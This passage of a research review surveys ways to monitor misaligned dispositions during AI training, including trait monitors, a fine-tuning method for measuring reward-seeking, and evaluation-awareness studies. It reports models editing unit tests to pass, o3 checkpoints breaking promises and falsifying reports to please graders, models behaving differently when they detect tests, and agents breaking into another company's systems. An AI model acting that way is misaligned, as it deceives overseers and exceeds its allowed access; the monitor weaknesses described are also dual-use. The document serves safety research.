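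The seven trait values did worse here. The same type of classifier, given these values and the step number, flagged 95% of the harmless checkpoints in Llama and 47% in Qwen. The extra detail that helped in short runs seems to have made the monitor more sensitive to the runs it was calibrated on.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompts. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the 70 system prompts that define the traits, the monitor ranked checkpoints almost as well, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. For some traits, the monitor may also lack a direction to start from. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method can fail to extract a persona vector, although researchers could recover one by transferring it from a related fine-tuned model.

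Ordinary post-training would be a harder setting than any of these, because companies deliberately change such traits in their models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes character training, in which developers shape a model's personality and values through fine-tuning. A monitor would have to distinguish the intended changes from simultaneous unwanted ones, and its calibration runs would need examples of both.

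### Tendencies that the behavioural test misses

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated this monitor to predict the result of a behavioural test, so it has difficulty detecting tendencies that such tests miss. If a disposition doesn't affect the answers to the 72 questions, calibration runs with that disposition are labelled safe, and the predictor learns to treat the matching drift as harmless.

The predictions generalise somewhat beyond those questions. Nghiem and colleagues scored the same held-out checkpoints on a separate set of 140 prompts about the seven traits, using a different grader. The monitor's predictions explained 83% of the variation in that score. But both tests measure open misbehaviour in response to direct questions, so they would probably miss many of the same things.

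Nghiem and colleagues did not test the monitor on deliberately hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that a particular phrase triggers or a model behaving well because it detects a test. The 115 neutral prompts wouldn't contain the trigger phrase, so a model with a backdoor might show little drift on them. Nghiem and colleagues also leave open whether the monitor would work in reinforcement learning.

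Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B would be a good test case because it passed the ordinary test but misbehaved under hostile prompts. If the trait directions had already shifted in such a model, with no similar shift in a comparison model trained on secure code, the monitor would have detected a disposition that the ordinary test missed.

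## Reward-seeking and test awareness in large reinforcement-learning runs

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader, such as a set of unit tests or another model, scores what the model does. A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader checks and aiming for that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tracked this disposition across checkpoints of a large training run at OpenAI.

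### Opposing beliefs about the grader

In Brown and Young's mazes, a red ring and a black cross can distinguish an agent that follows colour from one that follows shape. Højmark and colleagues set up a similar conflict by making a model believe that the grader favours one action while its users or developers want the opposite. They then observe which action the model takes.

They could have put these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe them, or might treat them as a test. In one transcript, a model that read about such a conflict decided to side with the users because it thought that graders would reward this. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on invented documents, so that it seems to know the preferences already:

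1. They write a description of a world in which an authority, such as OpenAI's grader, prefers a certain coding style.
2. A language model turns the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers the style and a second authority prefers its opposite.
4. They fine-tune another copy with the two preferences swapped.
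5. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses the style.

The other authorities are the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. The styles are neutral choices in Python, such as single or double quotation marks. In one invented transcript of a staff meeting, OpenAI's leaders call double quotes a commitment. The documents never show a model following a preference, because the fine-tuned model might just imitate that behavior.

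The result is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

p is how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it, and q is how often it does so when the grader prefers the opposite. A positive gap means the model uses the style more often when the grader prefers it. Rates of 60% and 40% give a gap of 0.81, while 99% and 90% give 2.40, although the second pair of rates is closer together. This scale stops the gap from shrinking just because a model already uses a style nearly all the time.

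Both copies need to learn two opposing preferences. In early experiments that used one authority at a time, models inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership must agree. A model that learns only what the grader likes might adopt the style to please its users.

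### Models with a known aim

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). They then measured how each copy resolved conflicts between that authority and each of three others, in four kinds of coding task. Of the 36 average gaps, 33 favoured the authority the copy was trained to please.

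The three exceptions were kinds of task in which the user-pleasing copy sided slightly with the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training had moved the copy towards users without fully reversing this. A positive gap may therefore reflect something about the documents or the original model, so a change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence than its absolute size. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their short training may have taught these copies surface patterns instead of deep preferences.

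A more independent test used two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Redwood had trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the unit tests, and both had learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python tasks, measuring which of two ways they chose to build a list. The figures are differences in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs that include the grader.

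| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the cheating models had become more responsive to the grader on a matter unrelated to their cheating. Redwood Research had also noticed more explicit reward-seeking in the gpt-oss model's reasoning than in Kimi's, which is consistent with the larger change in gpt-oss.

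### A growing gap during OpenAI's o3 run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an OpenAI run that trained a version of its o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these involved a moral choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they scored only the style of the code.

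Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

That probability seems to cover only the randomness in sampling answers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model per condition, so the experiment can't show how much the gap would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning or wrote new documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task where the model makes a promise, but it was smaller on two other tasks, and uncertain or slightly negative against some authorities.

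### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The fine-tuned model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

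| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 70 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling error is too small to explain either difference. In a second test, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, the late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one.

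The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so an ordinary test would have revealed the dishonesty. The intervention adds evidence about why the model was dishonest, since it mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Documents in favour of task completion hardly changed the rate, perhaps because the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward completion.

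The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than usual after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more salient. The situation in this test also resembles those in the documents, so it is a less clean test of a general disposition than the one with quotation marks.

The same intervention could expose a model that behaves honestly in every ordinary test only because it believes that honesty earns reward.

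### Other reasons the gap might grow

A later checkpoint may learn the documents better or, because it reasons for longer, recall them more often. Suppose a model always sides with the grader when it recalls the documents, and the documents have no effect otherwise. If it recalls them in 20% of its answers early in training and in 60% later, the difference between its two rates triples, even though its behavior when it recalls them hasn't changed.

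The stable results for pairs without the grader don't rule out this explanation, because remembering the documents more often won't create a preference between users and OpenAI's leadership if the model has none. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

Reinforcement learning could also make facts about the grader easier for the model to recall than facts about the leadership. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader favors single quotes but not that the leadership favors double quotes. Failing to recall the leadership's preference is weaker evidence of misalignment than knowingly choosing the grader over the leadership. But in another transcript, the model recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then plans to break its promise because the tests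 would otherwise fail. Højmark and colleagues chose both transcripts by hand, so they don't show how often either behavior occurs.

Fine-tuning also creates a new model, while the conclusion is about the original. The researchers did not check for side effects by comparing the two models on a broad set of unrelated prompts. A negative result would be hard to interpret too, because they needed many attempts to find a fine-tuning recipe that worked, and the fine-tuned models sometimes failed to use what they had learned. All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run.

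### A rival to an internal signal

Højmark and colleagues change the model's weights with fine-tuning, then count what the altered copies do. Their method concerns what a model believes, but it measures behaviour after an intervention and does not read anything inside the model. A developer could use the behavioural gap instead of an internal signal.

This method requires much more computation than most internal signals. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, so the 36 copies for one checkpoint needed about 720 million. Once calibrated, the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues needs only 115 prompts per checkpoint. Testing only one style and one pair of authorities would take two copies and save most of the computation, but a single style might give a misleading result.

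The method tests whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behavior. A probe for thoughts about grading might respond just as strongly in a model that still does what its developers want.

Reading the model's written reasoning would be much easier, but it may not distinguish the checkpoints. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed 39–42% of their final actions at it. The checkpoints differed little on these measures, while the contrasting documents produced very different results at the early and late checkpoints. In other work that the paper cites, reasoning about graders increased over the run, so the result depends on the tasks.

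Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in the gap as a warning that a grader is rewarding unintended behaviour. They haven't tried this in a live run, and four checkpoints are too few to measure how early the warning would come. The gap could still help to check internal signals. A probe reading that rose with the gap across checkpoints would be better evidence that the probe works than agreement with a test the model can recognise.

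### Recognising a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, released by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, measured how often models recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). This rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI run that trained for capabilities without safety training. Højmark and colleagues later took their earliest and latest checkpoints from the models in this study.

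The rise to 20.6% was presumably measured like the other awareness rates in the same summary, by counting cases where a model states in its reasoning that it may be in a test. That rate can rise because the model recognises more tests or because it more often mentions the ones it recognises. For example, if a model recognised 40% of tests throughout training, but mentioned this in 5% of those cases at first and in 50% later, the rate would rise from 2% to 20%. An internal measure might distinguish between the two explanations.

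The study mainly examined a training method that teaches models to reason about a written rule against scheming before they act. OpenAI reports that covert actions by o3, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% with this training. Over the same training, o3's stated awareness of tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. To test whether this awareness affects behaviour, the researchers removed sentences like "This might be an alignment test" from the models' reasoning, or inserted them. This changed how often the models acted covertly, so part of the improvement probably came from models noticing the test.

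Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates its results. This ability makes all behavioural monitoring harder, because a test that worked on early checkpoints may become less informative later in the same run.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that stated awareness increased over training in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as it did in OpenAI's run, citing the model's system card (the safety report published with a model). It adds that awareness still rose in the anti-scheming training after the researchers filtered out examples that mentioned being tested.

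### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic has also looked for test awareness in activations. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring unspoken awareness of evaluations, inhibiting the internal representations of that awareness, and looking for unspoken awareness of graders in training transcripts.

Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's findings on two later models. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A monitor that read only the text would have missed these cases.

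The findings for Claude Fable 5 come closer to tracking a change over training. Using linear probes, Anthropic found that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. This distinction became stronger over training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from the grader representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

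The steering result shows that the model used the representation, but not that it preferred pleasing the grader to doing the task. A programmer who forgets that tests exist may also write code that fails them. A model that can tell which environments are easy to cheat in could use that knowledge to cheat or to report the flaw. To find out which, researchers could measure the gap between grader and developer at the same snapshots.

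The summary doesn't specify whether Anthropic took the Fable 5 readings during the run or afterwards from saved snapshots. It also doesn't compare the timing of the readings with a change in behaviour. The readings therefore show that an alignment-relevant internal signal can grow during a frontier model's training, but not that it would have given early warning.

### What can stop a training run

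An internal signal affects training only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards when a model reaches thresholds for dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It lists deliberate underperformance and undermining of safeguards by models as subjects for further research, but sets no comparable thresholds for them.

OpenAI came closer to a rule based on an internal signal in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff,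 who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools in models at least as capable as its Sol model.

Here an internal signal can start a process that ends in a pause, but it doesn't decide the outcome. The classifiers look for concerning activity in progress, such as an attempt to steal data, and don't compare checkpoints to see whether a tendency toward it is growing. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, by late October OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs skipped the activation stage and went straight to review by another model.

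The guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 deal more directly with dispositions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block further progress. The newspaper doesn't specify how OpenAI would measure test recognition. If developers counted only written statements, a model could pass by no longer mentioning that it suspects a test. The guidelines reduce the pressure to do this by hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't directly reward concealment.

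*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of headings from the same guidelines, including alignment tests, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier state. Neither this list nor the newspaper's account mentions measurements of parameters or activations as grounds for stopping, but both are condensed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that each stage of development requires a safety review, and that OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

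These published accounts of OpenAI's rules include no requirement to base the decision to continue a run on how an internal signal changes between checkpoints. This conclusion applies only to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October 2026 with tighter security. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after behavioural tests showed more deception than in the previous model.

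Internal measurements may soon have a larger role. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models during training runs and publish their findings. If they find a signal of a growing disposition, OpenAI will have to decide how large a change should stop a run.
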